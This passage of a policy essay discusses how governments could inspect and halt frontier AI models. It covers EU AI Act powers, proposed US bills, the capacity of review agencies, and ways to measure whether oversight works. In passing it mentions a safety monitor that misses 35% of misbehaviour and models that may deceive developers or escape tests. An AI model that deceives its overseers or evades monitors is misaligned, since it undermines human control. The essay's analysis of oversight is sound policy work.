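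Political misuse is a more serious objection, as an episode in June 2026 shows. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Legislators from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

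The administration may have had a good reason, but the episode supports ARI's point that officials already stop models without clear rules. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons from a named official, an expiry date and a fast appeal. It would also give every later administration a legal power to stop models, which is a drawback where courts are slow or weak.

A state should probably use "comply or explain" for most findings and reserve hold points for the internal deployment and public release of a substantially more capable model. Training should continue unless a test crosses a limit set in advance. A monitor's 35% failure rate might not justify stopping all of a company's work, but it could justify refusing to let a more capable model work under that monitor.

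### Powers in force and powers on paper

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its obligations, restrict the model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and can make any commitments the developer offers binding.

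Under Article 101, a developer that ignores such a measure or refuses access to its model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20bn, the maximum is €600m, compared with $3m for a repeated violation in Illinois. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers do not create a hold point, because a model can enter the market before the Commission examines it. A withdrawal would apply only to the European market, so the developer could keep training and using the model in California.

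On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor and the committee could give evaluators someone to report to, but the government cannot punish a company that ignores them.

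The executive order of June 2026 is voluntary too, and MeriTalk notes that it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of models before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial modifications. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

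The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it if the government missed its deadline. As MeriTalk describes them, the reviews would not cover a model's tendency to deceive its developer or escape from a test.

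Other bills would give the government different powers. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and, for the 2025 bill, on Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

| Bill | What it would allow or forbid | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | The work presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
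| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown, and developers would have to be able to carry it out | After certain catastrophic incidents |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Developers could not deploy a model without taking part in Energy Department tests, and would face daily fines for violations | Training used more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bars the release of superintelligence and pauses advanced AI development | The pause lasts until a federal safety agency exists |
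| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Prohibits models capable of improving themselves through successive generations | Until federal safeguards are in place |

The FRONTIER Act is the most relevant to inspections because its emergency power expressly covers internal use. But the threat must be "imminent", which is a high bar. Finding that a monitor misses 35% of misbehaviour is a good reason to require a repair, but perhaps not proof that a catastrophe is about to happen. The regulator would need milder powers for ordinary findings like this. The shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act would come too late to prevent the first disaster.

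None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan may advance a reworked FRONTIER Act without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Senator Maria Cantwell, a leading Democrat on technology, has proposed continuous testing by government and third parties, but her staff had not decided how to enforce it, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

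The Democrats hold about 60% of the House and 56% of the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. A law creating a compulsory hold point would therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

OpenAI's proposal and the American AI Security Act both let a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. Khan, writing about OpenAI's version, points out that the effectiveness of such a review depends on the agency's capacity, since models are released unreviewed when the agency is overloaded.

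If five developers each made six major releases a year, there would be 30 reviews. At 30 days per review, two or three would be open on an average day (30 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5). If the NSA extended every review by 30 days, about five would be open.

Three review teams are not always enough for an average of 2.5 releases, because releases do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, each occupies one team for the full 30 days, and there are no extensions, a standard queueing formula gives the number of models that arrive when every team is busy. The agency cannot finish reviewing those models in time.

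| Review teams | Models a year that miss review, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 |

The agency therefore needs about twice as many teams as the average workload would require. Some would often be idle, and could spend that time building tests. Extensions would let the agency complete many of the reviews it would otherwise miss, but it would spend the extra time clearing its backlog instead of studying difficult models. The workload could be higher still, because the American AI Security Act also covers substantial modifications, and competitors often release models close together.

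A developer with six releases a year finishes one about every 61 days. A fully extended review takes 60 days, so it would end just as the next model arrived. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check. If building takes less time than checking, reviewers will fall further behind with every release.

Automatic permission prevents an underfunded or hostile agency from blocking a model by doing nothing. Khan suggests funding the agency to match the number of reviews, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The second option would work better if the agency had to explain the delay publicly and get a court's approval to extend again. The review deadline should also be paused while the developer owes the agency information. Otherwise, a developer could release a model without review by answering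 slowly.

### Telling a working regime from a formal one

A country can have evaluators, reports and a board committee without any of them affecting what a developer does. If the regulator published four figures for each developer, they would help outsiders find out whether this oversight has any effect.

| Figure | What to ask | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that changed a decision | Which release, permission or training plan changed, and how? | The developer may have planned the change already |
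| Time from warning to action | What were the typical and longest times for serious findings? | The developer may count a meeting as action |
| Requests refused | What did the evaluators ask for, and why did the developer refuse? | Zero may mean that they have stopped asking for anything difficult |
| Recommendations left open | How many serious ones are overdue, and who tested the finished ones? | Many trivial repairs can hide one important omission |

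Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. They do not treat the number of stops as a score, because a developer that changes its plans early may never need to be stopped. They also ask for a named person behind each decision, the date the arrangement took effect, and a power to stop work that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested it, the organisation should say so.

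Suppose evaluators make 40 recommendations to each of two developers. The first developer completes 38, refuses no requests and changes no decisions, but the remaining two recommendations concern serious problems and are nine months overdue. The second completes 25 and refuses three requests, but it delays a release by two weeks and twice tightens its agents' permissions after a warning. Oversight is clearly having more effect at the second developer, despite its lower completion rate.

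A very careful developer might also have few decisions to change. A regulator can learn more from a drill, such as asking the developer without warning to halt a group of internal agents while evaluators time the response. If staff spend the first hour working out who is allowed to give the order, the developer cannot yet rely on its written procedure.
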